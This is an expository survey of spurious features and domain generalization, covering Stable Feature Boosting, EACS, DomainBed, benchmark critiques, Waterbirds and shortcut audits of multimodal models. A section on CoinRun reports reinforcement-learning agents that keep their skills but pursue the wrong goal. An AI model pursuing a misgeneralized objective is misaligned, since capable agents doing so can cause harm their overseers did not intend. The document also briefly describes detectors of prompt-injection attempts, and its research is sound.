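The AND-mask can fail in another way when there are no domain labels. Parascandolo and colleagues suggest treating each example as its own domain. If grass appears in 80% of cow pictures and a cow in all of them, one data set is enough to reject the grass. They acknowledge that this is a much stricter idea of invariance, and that with some mislabeled pictures the method might discard the cow as well. In the pooled running example, A is right on 75% of pictures and S on 80%, so at zero weights the gradient signs sum to 50% of the maximum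 for A and 60% for S. A threshold of 0.55 would block A, the invariant feature, and let through S, the spurious one.

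## When the spurious feature is worth keeping

Discarding S wastes information in almost every domain, because S is uninformative only at s = 0.5. At any other value, it can help anyone who knows its current agreement rate. At s = 0.2, for example, a rule that predicts the opposite of S is right on 80% of pictures, five percentage points more than A.

If s is known, A keeps its weight of log 3 and S gets the usual weight of log(s/(1 − s)), which is negative when s is below 0.5. At s = 0.2, the weight of S is −log 4 and the log loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for A alone. But s is hard to estimate in a domain with no labeled pictures.

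### Estimating the agreement rate without labels

A and S have the same value when both are right or both are wrong. If they are independent given the label, this happens with probability

0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s

Anyone can count how often the shape and the background indicate the same animal in unlabeled pictures. If they agree in 35% of pictures from a new domain, then s = (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.2, and the most accurate rule is to predict the opposite of S.

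S can improve accuracy only if s is above 0.75 or below 0.25, which means A and S agree on more than 62.5% or fewer than 37.5% of pictures. Between these limits, knowing s improves only the confidence.

The estimate is noisier than one from labeled data, because solving for s doubles any error in the measured rate. At s = 0.2, estimating s equally well takes about 5.7 times as many unlabeled pictures as labeled ones. About 1,400 unlabeled pictures put the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at 0.25, the point where going against S is no longer better than following A.

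The calculation assumes that A's agreement rate is still 75% and that A and S are independent given the label. The next table shows what happens when the first assumption fails. In each row, someone assumes A is right 75% of the time, estimates s from the measured rate, and picks the rule that looks most accurate.

| True rate of A | True rate of S | A and S agree | Estimated s | Rule chosen | Its accuracy |
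|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 35% | 20% | Against S | 80% |
| 90% | 20% | 26% | 2% | Against S | 80% |
| 60% | 90% | 58% | 66% | Follow A | 60% |
| 20% | 75% | 35% | 20% | Against S | 25% |

In the second row A has improved, and following it would have been right 90% of the time. The estimate also makes S look almost perfectly reversed, so the predictor becomes overconfident, with a log loss of 0.62 compared with 0.40 for the old A-only predictor. In the third row, following S would have been right 90% of the time. The last row is the worst, because A's accuracy has collapsed and S still works, but the frequencies of A and S are exactly the same as in the first row, so no amount of unlabeled data is enough to tell the two situations apart.

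Dependence between the two features' errors can do similar damage. Suppose that s is 0.6, as in domain 2, but that bad light tends to spoil the shape and the background in the same pictures. Both features are then right on 50% of pictures instead of 45%, and both wrong on 15% instead of 10%. They agree on 65% of pictures, which gives an estimate of s = 0.8. The chosen rule therefore follows S and is right 60% of the time, while A is right 75% of the time. Stronger dependence is at least detectable in some cases. If A and S agreed on 85% of pictures, the estimate of s would be 1.2, which is impossible because s cannot exceed 1.

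### Stable Feature Boosting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* turns this calculation into a method for learned features, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). SFB uses the stable feature's predictions as provisional labels in the new domain, and a second classifier learns from them how to use the unstable feature there.

The second classifier has to use the unstable feature, S, alone. If it also used A, it would give S a weight of zero, because A already accounts for the provisional labels. These labels contain errors that make S look less informative than it is, so the method has to correct for them.

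Let Ŷ be the provisional label, drawn at random with the probabilities that A gives. Let c₊ be the share of true cows that it labels correctly and c₋ the share of true camels. Because Ŷ depends only on A, and A is independent of S given the label, its error rates don't depend on S. Therefore

P(Ŷ = +1 | S) = c₊ P(Y = +1 | S) + (1 − c₋) P(Y = −1 | S)

and solving for the true probability gives

P(Y = +1 | S) = [P(Ŷ = +1 | S) + c₋ − 1] / (c₊ + c₋ − 1)

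By the theorem, this exactly recovers the relation between S and the label when the label has two values, the features are independent given the label, and A is informative. Because A is informative, c₊ + c₋ is above 1, so the denominator is positive. A final step combines the two features with the same log-odds rule as before.

In the running example, A gives a probability of 0.75 to one animal and 0.25 to the other, so a provisional label is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. This can be calculated from A's predictions without true labels. At s = 0.2, 42.5% of pictures with a pasture background get the provisional label "cow". The correction gives (0.425 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.2, the true value of s. Without it, S would get a weight of about −0.30 instead of −1.39, and the predictor would still follow A whenever the features conflicted.

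The second classifier can become more accurate than the one that supplied its labels, as S does here. In principle, the stable feature only has to be slightly better than chance, but the amount of data needed grows quickly as its accuracy approaches chance. The correction multiplies errors in the measured frequency by 4 when A is right 75% of the time, and by 100 when A is right 55% of the time. With unlimited unlabeled data and a second classifier that learns to predict the provisional labels, the combined predictor converges to the best one for the new domain.

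Two counterexamples in the paper show why the conditions matter. In the first, A and S are independent fair bits, and the label is either A × S or A × (1 − S). Both labels have the same relation to A but opposite relations to S, so we can't use A's predictions to tell which one applies. In the second, A is uninformative, so we can't use it to learn how S relates to the label.

SFB first has to find the two kinds of features in the training domains. It uses the IRM penalty to encourage stability and a second penalty to encourage independence given the label, then calibrates the stable classifier by rescaling its outputs.

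On Colored MNIST with color reversed in the test domain, accuracy was 70.6% before adaptation and 88.1% after it. A model trained on labeled test-domain data reached 89.9%. With a single round of provisional labels and no error correction or rescaling, accuracy was 78.0%. Adding the correction raised it to 83.4%, rescaling the stable classifier as well raised it to 84.9%, and repeating the labeling with the improved predictor raised it to 88.1%.

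The experiments also varied how often color agreed with the label in the test domain. Two comparison methods retrain all of a model's layers on its own predictions.

| Method | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 97.5% | 79.7% | 52.5% | 25.1% | 7.6% |
| Pooled, retrained on own predictions | 100.0% | 80.2% | 50.1% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| IRM | 70.6% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
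| IRM, retrained on own predictions | 99.6% | 79.5% | 63.5% | 76.4% | 98.2% |
| SFB | 100.0% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 79.3% | 98.9% |

SFB improves on IRM at both extremes of the color-label correlation but not in the middle, as the two-feature calculation predicts. Retraining a pooled model on its own predictions makes it rely more on color, so its accuracy falls to zero when color is fully reversed. Starting from a stable model therefore matters more than the retraining.

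As in other work on this benchmark, the researchers chose the settings of all methods by test-domain performance, a practice they call far from ideal. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, SFB reached 90.3% accuracy, while pooled training and IRM each reached 90.2%. The researchers expect SFB to help only where enforcing stability already helps. On artificial data built to violate independence, SFB still reached 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for IRM. They suggest that a weaker condition may be enough but have not identified it. The example of bad light shows that some dependence does cause harm.

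Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, use unlabeled data in a related way. They assume that only the joint frequencies of the label and a "nuisance" factor, such as the background, change between domains. Their method re-estimates these frequencies with expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the frequencies to fit the guesses. The method can therefore also adjust when the balance of labels changes. They report better results than pooled training and invariance methods on image, text and chest X-ray data.

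### A stand-in for a hidden cause

So far A has been available and S has merely added to it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a case where an unstable feature replaces something nobody measured. In their linear model, H is a hidden cause of Y, C is an observed cause, and X is a proxy, a feature that carries indirect information about H:

Y = H + C + noise

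X = H − C + noise

H, C and both noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Adding C to X gives H plus noise, so a predictor that uses both can partly recover H. On undisturbed training data, the best prediction from C alone is C, and the best prediction from both is 1.5C + 0.5X. Keeping those coefficients fixed gives the following average squared errors when one variable changes.

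| Change in the new domain | C only | C and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of H rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to H | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The proxy becomes more valuable when H changes, because it is the only observed variable that reflects the change. It does harm only when something disturbs X itself, and in this example only when the added noise has a variance above 2. An invariance test doesn't help when the mean of H varies across the training domains, because then no set of observed features, not even the observed cause C alone, has a stable relation to Y.

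Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), learns from many training domains when to use which features:

1. It fits one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled data.
2. It summarizes the features in each training domain, for example by their standard deviations and correlations, and measures each predictor's error there.
3. It trains a selector, such as a small decision tree, to pick the predictor with the lowest error given the summary.
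4. In a new domain, it computes the summary from unlabeled data and applies the selector. A softer version averages the predictors instead of picking one.

The selector, EACS, can learn to drop X when X's variance is unusually high relative to C's. In simulations with shifts in the mean of H and added noise in C or X, EACS had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both features and 3.38 for using C alone. EACS needs some training domains in which X has failed as a proxy. With no disturbances in training, it did no better than always using both features (each method had an error of 2.42). With only five training domains per type of shift and very noisy outcomes, EACS did worse, with an error of 2.80 compared with 2.49 for always using both features.

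The last two rows of the table above show a limit of any method of this kind. Noise in X and noise in H both raise the variance of X from 3 to 7 and leave its covariance with C at −1. The unlabeled data look the same in both cases, but X should be dropped in one and kept in the other. The same ambiguity arose in the two-feature model, where a failure of A could look like a reversal of S.

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They treated each of 730 days as a domain and used temperature, "feeling" temperature, humidity and wind speed as features. They compared EACS with several fixed predictors and with a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient vary with the day's weather summary.

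| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Ordinary pooled regression | 35.08 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |

Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features and predicted a constant. EACS had about 4% less error than pooled regression, and the contextual predictor had about 13% less. Adjusting how much each feature counts helped more here than choosing which features to use.

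That flexibility is risky in unfamiliar domains. In a second test, on census incomes with each state as a domain, the two adaptive methods were nearly tied and only slightly better than pooled regression. Replacing the learned summary with a fixed one nearly doubled the contextual predictor's error, mainly because of Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for pooled regression. EACS can only choose among or average predictors that already fit the pooled data, so an unusual summary increases its error less.

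### How removing a feature can lower accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the other features fully determine the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an example using a regression with fewer training examples than features. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ (here s is a feature, not an agreement rate). The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

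Many sets of weights fit this example, and training finds the one with the smallest norm. Without s, the weights are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, they are 1 on z₁, 0 on z₂ and 1 on s. The second model predicts z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂, so it uses α instead of 0 for the unknown coefficient of z₂. The true coefficient is 2, so using s reduces the error if α is between 0 and 4 and increases it if α is below 0 or above 4. At α = 2 the model with s makes no errors, and at α = −2 its errors are twice those of the model without s.

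The effect of removing the spurious feature depends on which directions the training data leave unobserved and how much those directions vary in the new data. Khani and Liang prove that the values of the target and the spurious feature alone are generally not enough to determine whether removal helps. Balancing the data so that the two are unrelated is therefore not enough either.

The neural network experiments compared a model that received an attribute as an extra input with one that did not. One task was to read the left of two handwritten digits. The right digit matched the left one 90% of the time, and the right digit's value was the extra input. The other task was to tell from a portrait whether a celebrity wore lipstick, and the extra input was whether the celebrity wore earrings. Each model had 1,000 labeled examples.

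| Test pictures | With the spurious feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits, same values | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits, different values | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| Portraits, all | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Portraits, lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Portraits, earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by a point or less and greatly improved accuracy for the groups that broke the pattern, which is a good trade for someone who cares about the worst group. The gap between the models also shrank with more training data, which leaves fewer directions unobserved.

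Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a second small regression, two spurious features each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1. In the portraits, removing hair color from a model that also used earrings lowered its accuracy on the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%. Removing the background in the cow problem could similarly make a network rely more on lighting or camera angle.

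Khani and Liang recover most of the lost average accuracy with self-training. The model that uses the spurious feature labels a large unlabeled set, and a second model is trained on those labels without the feature. On the digits, the second model matched the first at 92.7%, and on the portraits it reached 83.2%. This method uses the spurious feature to produce labels for learning from the stable ones, the reverse of SFB, so the unlabeled data must come from a domain where the spurious feature still predicts the label.

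### Discarding, limiting or relearning

The choice depends on what someone knows about the new domain. The table gives the log loss of three policies in the running example. The small weight is log 1.5, which suits a lower limit of 0.6 on s. The last column assumes the estimate of s is exact.

| Agreement rate s | Discard S | Small weight on S | Relearn S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0 |
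| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Discarding S is right when s could be anything and pictures must be classified one at a time, because there is no batch from which to estimate s. It is also right when s can change faster than anyone can measure it, as when insurance customers respond to a pricing rule. Giving S a small positive weight is right when there is good reason to believe s stays above some limit greater than one half. This requires no data from the new domain, but the benefit is modest.

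Relearning S gives the largest gains, but it requires a sizable batch from a single domain and good reason to trust both A's rate and the independence assumption. A mixed batch gives only an average, so if s is 1 in half of the pictures and 0 in the other half, the estimate is 0.5 and S looks useless. A few labels make relearning much safer. With 100 labeled pictures, the standard error of each feature's measured rate is about four percentage points. That is small enough to detect a collapse of A from 75% to 20%, which can't be detected from unlabeled data, but too large to detect a decline from 75% to 70%.

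## How far the lesson holds for trained networks and real data

The toy model gives the classifier A and S as two separate inputs. A network that receives pixels, text or game screens has to learn to compute both, so its size, earlier training and settings also affect which feature it uses. On standard image benchmarks, methods designed to avoid spurious features have seldom beaten well-tuned pooled training by much, which is the main challenge to applying the toy model's lesson in practice.

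### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that nobody could compare published results fairly because researchers had tested their methods under such different conditions. They built DomainBed, a program that runs every method under the same conditions. Its first version had seven image collections, nine training methods and three rules for choosing a method's settings. For each collection, they held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out domain. They tried 20 random settings for each method in each test and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

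The table gives average accuracy over the seven collections.

| How the settings were chosen | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on spare examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy on each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy on spare examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

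No method beat pooled training by more than one point under any of the rules. Pooled training also did better than earlier published results, scoring 85.7% on PACS compared with 84.5% for the best specialized method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this is due to a larger network, random changes to the training images (such as cropping and recoloring) and careful tuning.

Only one of the seven collections, Colored MNIST, closely resembles the toy model. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the domains in the other six change how the images look but probably not which label is correct. On Colored MNIST, with the first rule, pooled training scored 52.0% and IRM scored 51.8%.

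The two-feature model explains the 52%. Color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. When either of the first two is the test domain, the training data include the third, where the correlation is reversed, so color agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time in training. A model trained on the pooled data then predicts from the digit and is right 75% of the time. When the third domain is the test domain, color agrees with the label 85% of the time in training, so the model predicts from color and is right 10% of the time. The three accuracies average 53.3%, close to the measured figure.

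IRM did no better because of how the settings were chosen. When the training domains are the 90% and 80% ones, a model that follows color is right on 85% of spare training examples, and a model that follows the digit is right on 75%. The first rule therefore rejects any setting at which IRM has succeeded. Leaving out one of the two training domains doesn't solve this, because the stable feature can't be identified from a single domain. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%, but a real user wouldn't have test-domain data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

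### Later comparisons

On PACS, the gaps have grown a little. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for pooled training, 81.1% for IRM, 85.5% for Fishr and 87.3% for the best method. That method uses a network that sends each input through only a few of its many parts, so some of its lead may come from the architecture.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study of models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and chose settings by accuracy on the training domains.

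| Task | Pooled training | Best specialized method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which fits the second and fourth rows better than the other two. However, the third column shows the best of eight methods for each row, chosen after the results were known. MOOSA won the last three rows, but other methods beat it on both action tasks when the models also received optical flow, a record of movement between video frames. The method that won the first row came last on motor faults, slightly below pooled training, so success on one task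 doesn't guarantee success on another.

The older benchmarks may also have become too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that their domains are not well separated, and that CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images, does well on them with no further training. This may be because CLIP's training data contained similar or identical images. If so, a high score would be weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar domains.

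### Tests that reward the spurious feature

A benchmark can reveal reliance on S only if S is less accurate than A in the test domain. Suppose several models each follow S on a randomly chosen share t of pictures and A on the rest. On the pooled training data of the running example, their accuracy is 75 + 5t percent, so the models that use S most score highest in training. In a test domain where S has agreement rate s, their accuracy is 75 + (100s − 75)t percent.

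| Agreement rate s in the test domain | Change in test accuracy per extra point of training accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | +3 points |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −3 points |
| 0.2 | −11 points |

In the first row, the distribution has shifted, but relying on S still improves accuracy. Pooled training therefore does better on such a test than a method that successfully removes S.

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate inside the training domains also tend to be more accurate outside them. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line", and some have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that it reflects a flaw in the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift between domains to reveal a model's reliance on spurious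 features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited show the pattern, so they consider those unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features.

Some benchmark designers have avoided harmful reversals on purpose. *NICO++* (2023) measures how much the images change between domains and how much the relation between image and label changes. It presents having the smallest change in that relation as one of its strengths. Keeping the relation stable is sensible for testing whether a model recognizes objects in new styles, but it excludes the change that makes S dangerous. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the natural-image data sets in DomainBed don't build in explicit correlations between domain and label, while Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but have no new test domains.

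The specialized methods can still do poorly when the test domain includes a reversal. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and flipped them in the test domain. With extreme correlations, pooled training relied completely on the shortcut and did worse than chance. The specialized methods did better, but their accuracy was still poor compared with that of a model trained on data without the shortcut. So the benchmark critique, which explains why pooled training can win when S stays useful, isn't evidence that the specialized methods work when S fails.

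### Failures hidden by an average

Relying on a spurious feature can raise accuracy on a test domain overall while lowering it on many of the domain's examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such examples. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used their method, OODSelect, to search for a large subset of the test data on which models with higher accuracy in the training domains have lower accuracy. They checked each subset on models that had not been used to select it.

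| Data | Largest subset with a clearly reversed trend |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 75% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 50% |
| Objects in four visual datasets (VLCS) | 30% |
| Camera-trap animals | 25% |
| PACS | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy in the training hospitals and accuracy in the new hospital was 0.86 for all patients and −0.60 for the selected ones. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. In the camera-trap data, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones tended to show centered animals in daylight. The trend stayed positive on random subsets and was only weakly positive on the examples misclassified most often, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result.

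However, the size of such a subset doesn't measure how much the new domain has changed. In the pooled training data of the running example, only S is right on 20% of pictures and only A is right on 15%. If we delete slightly more than 5% of the pictures, all from the group where only S is right, A becomes more accurate than S on the rest. A subset of nearly 95% can therefore show a reversed trend without any distribution shift. The subsets are evidence that models use features that fail for many recognizable examples, which matters to any patients among them. But average accuracy would fall only if a future domain contained more such examples.

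Overall accuracy also doesn't show why a model failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes splitting a model's error in a new domain into components. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares question-answering models' scores on unfamiliar data sets with their reliance on specific shortcuts documented in earlier research, and challenges the assumption that the scores reveal this reliance.

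### Birds, negation words and chest tubes

The Waterbirds data set is close to the cow-and-camel problem. In their study of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues made it by combining photographs of birds with photographs of land or water, usually matching the background to the type of bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The bird determines the label, so Waterbirds corresponds to the version of the toy model in which A is always right. Geometric and statistical skew can then explain why a network still uses the background.

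With pooled training, a ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% with standard settings and to 84.6% with a strong penalty on large weights. The same kind of penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under pooled training to 21.3%. The penalty kept both methods from fitting every training example, so some training errors remained. Under pooled training, these errors fell in the smallest group, because its 56 images hardly affect the average loss.

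Language models trained on human-written examples have shown the same weakness. In MultiNLI, a natural language inference data set, negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are common in sentence pairs labeled as contradictions because of how the hired writers composed them. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples contain a negation word and have a second sentence that follows from the first. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group. With group DRO and a short training run, worst-group accuracy rose to 77.7% and average accuracy fell to 81.4%.

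In medicine, a shortcut can fail for the people who need the prediction. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Undiagnosed patients don't have the tube even if their lung has collapsed, so a model that relies on it would miss new cases.

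### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding certain outcomes, a spurious feature can become a goal the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the end therefore earned the same reward in every training level, just as two perfectly accurate features fit the labels equally well.

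When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new domain but pursues the wrong objective. They consider it potentially more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage pursuing a wrong goal.

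An agent can also collect a coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right, whatever was on the screen, got it in 55.50%. The difference could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, so its success rate is little evidence that it was looking for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin lay in a random place. Randomizing 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. Such a small share would not be enough in the running example, because A is right only 75% of the time. The best pooled predictor therefore follows S in conflicts until S is wrong on more than 25% of examples. The coin, however, always brings the reward, so even a few levels with a moved coin favor an agent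 that looks for it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could collect them anywhere in the level. A maze task needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then allowed the cheese to lie anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner is still a good way to start searching when the cheese is nearby.

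In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Color and shape never conflicted in the training data, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent should follow. Its preference for color must have come from the network and the training procedure.

### Shortcuts in multimodal and language models

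Large multimodal models take images and text as input and produce text. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested a way to find out which visual features such a model uses. Their method, visual concept ranking (VCR), has three main steps:

1. A second model scores each image for thousands of concepts, such as "red" or "round".
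2. For each concept, a regression finds the direction in the first model's internal activity that best matches those scores.
3. The method measures how much a small move in that direction changes the probability of an answer such as "malignant".

To check VCR, the researchers fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, on artificial pictures of simple objects. They used eight pairs of features, such as square or circle and empty or filled, and set the correlation between feature and label to one of five levels. They then changed the features in the pictures and measured the effect on the model's answers. Across 800 combinations of feature, correlation level and resampled training set, the VCR scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effects. The scores were more accurate for six of the pairs and failed for the two about position in the image.

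A further experiment reversed a shortcut, as in the toy model. In six pairs of features, one feature was positively correlated with the label throughout, while the other had a correlation of −0.8 in training and a positive one in the images used for the check. With balanced two-valued features, a correlation of −0.8 means an agreement rate of 10%. VCR identified the correct direction of the shortcut's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations between image features and the model's answers. Correlations can mislead here because features that predict the same label also tend to occur together. In domain 1 of the running example, a predictor that uses only the shape agrees with the background on 75% of pictures, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that it uses the background.

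The study's medical task was to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o was about equally accurate for patients with lighter and darker skin when given only the question. Adding example cases to the prompt improved its predictions for darker skin and worsened them for lighter skin. Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller open model, where they could look for the visual features behind it and test their hypotheses by editing the images.

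Text classifiers built on large language models can also depend on where their training data came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. For a classifier based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, evaluation on data sets left out of training revealed a gap of 8.4 percentage points. The paper tested seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the model's internal activity that identify the data set. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, though the tuning was not exhaustive and better settings may exist. Removing the directions made results worse, apparently because these directions overlap with those that indicate malice. In the toy model, by contrast, setting the weight of S to zero leaves A untouched.

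### Finding counterexamples with few labels

When labels are expensive, active learning uses a model to help choose which examples people should label next. The usual approach picks the examples the model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach can miss the most useful examples when the model relies on a spurious feature. In the paper's two-feature problem, the invariant feature determines the label, but most training points also fit the spurious one. The resulting classifier is confident over a large region where it is wrong, so the usual approach never picks examples from that region.

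The running example illustrates this if the background can vary in strength. Suppose S was wrong on only one training picture in 1,000, so its weight is 6.9, while A has a weight of 1.1. For a clear cow in a clear desert, the model gives "camel" a probability of 99.7%. For a cow on pasture so faint that S has a tenth of its usual strength, it gives "cow" a probability of 86%. Choosing by uncertainty would select the second picture, in which S and A agree, over the first, which would correct the model.

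Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead use records of each example's source, such as the camera or the country. They average the model's uncertainty over all unlabeled examples from each source and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. Sampling every source equally would be less efficient, because two sources can have the same distribution. In their example, Spain and Portugal may have similar birds and backgrounds, while Iceland differs from both. The researchers report better worst-group accuracy than with standard active learning.

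In the toy model, the pooled predictor's average uncertainty is highest in the domain where S is least reliable, and calculating it requires no labels. The predictor is less certain when A and S disagree, which they do on 25% of pictures in domain 1, 45% in domain 2 and 65% in a domain where s is 0.2.

### Whether scale supplies the second domain

Large models train on text and images from a huge number of sources, but they may still need special treatment of domains because most of this training is pooled. If the relation between two things depends on something the model can't observe, such as where a photograph was taken, the model learns the average relation over the training data. More data with the same mix doesn't change this, and even including the new domain isn't enough if its share of the training data differs from its share in later use.

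The argument becomes stronger when a model that learned by prediction has to act. Umbrellas on the street are good evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause it. A model that has only observed umbrellas and rain together may predict well and still choose useless actions. Its actions can also produce situations that were rare or absent in its training data.

Larger models and more varied data may help by making the invariant features easier to use. If a better network recognizes shapes well enough to raise A's agreement rate from 75% to 95%, the weight of A rises from 1.10 to 2.94, far above the pooled weight of S, 1.39. The model then follows the shape when the two features conflict, without any special method. More varied pictures also lower the agreement rate of S. But these improvements are enough only if A becomes more accurate than S. If 99% of the cows in the training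 data stand on grass and 99% of the camels in deserts, the shape has to match the label more than 99% of the time, and no network can achieve that if 2% of the labels are wrong at random.

Varied data can also teach a model to recognize which domain it is in. Suppose a model has learned how both domains of the running example work, assigns them equal probability, and is then given a few labeled pictures from the current one. One picture with a misleading background rules out domain 1. If the background is right on five pictures in a row, the probability of domain 1 rises to about 93%.

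This helps even in an unfamiliar domain. At s = 0.2, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the first three pictures has a misleading background. The model then follows A when A and S conflict, as it would in domain 2, and is right 75% of the time. However, if S had been right 80% of the time in domain 2, the model would still follow S and be right only 20% of the time. Varied training data helps here only if S was less reliable than A in some training domain.

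Text also states causes explicitly, as in textbooks and reports of experiments. People learn much of what they know about causes by reading, and a language model may be able to do the same. But it may not apply that knowledge when it makes an ordinary prediction. The results of *Escaping the SpuriVerse* on large vision-language models suggest that scale had not eliminated reliance on spurious features by 2025. In Stanford HAI's account, Salaudeen also rejects the assumption that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in use.

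Much of the disagreement is about fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a large model to a task. An optimistic view is that the large model has already learned both the reliable and the spurious features, so fine-tuning only has to change how much weight each one gets. That would take far less data than learning the features from scratch, but the data would still have to include examples in which the features conflict, and these can be as scarce as the 56 waterbirds on land.
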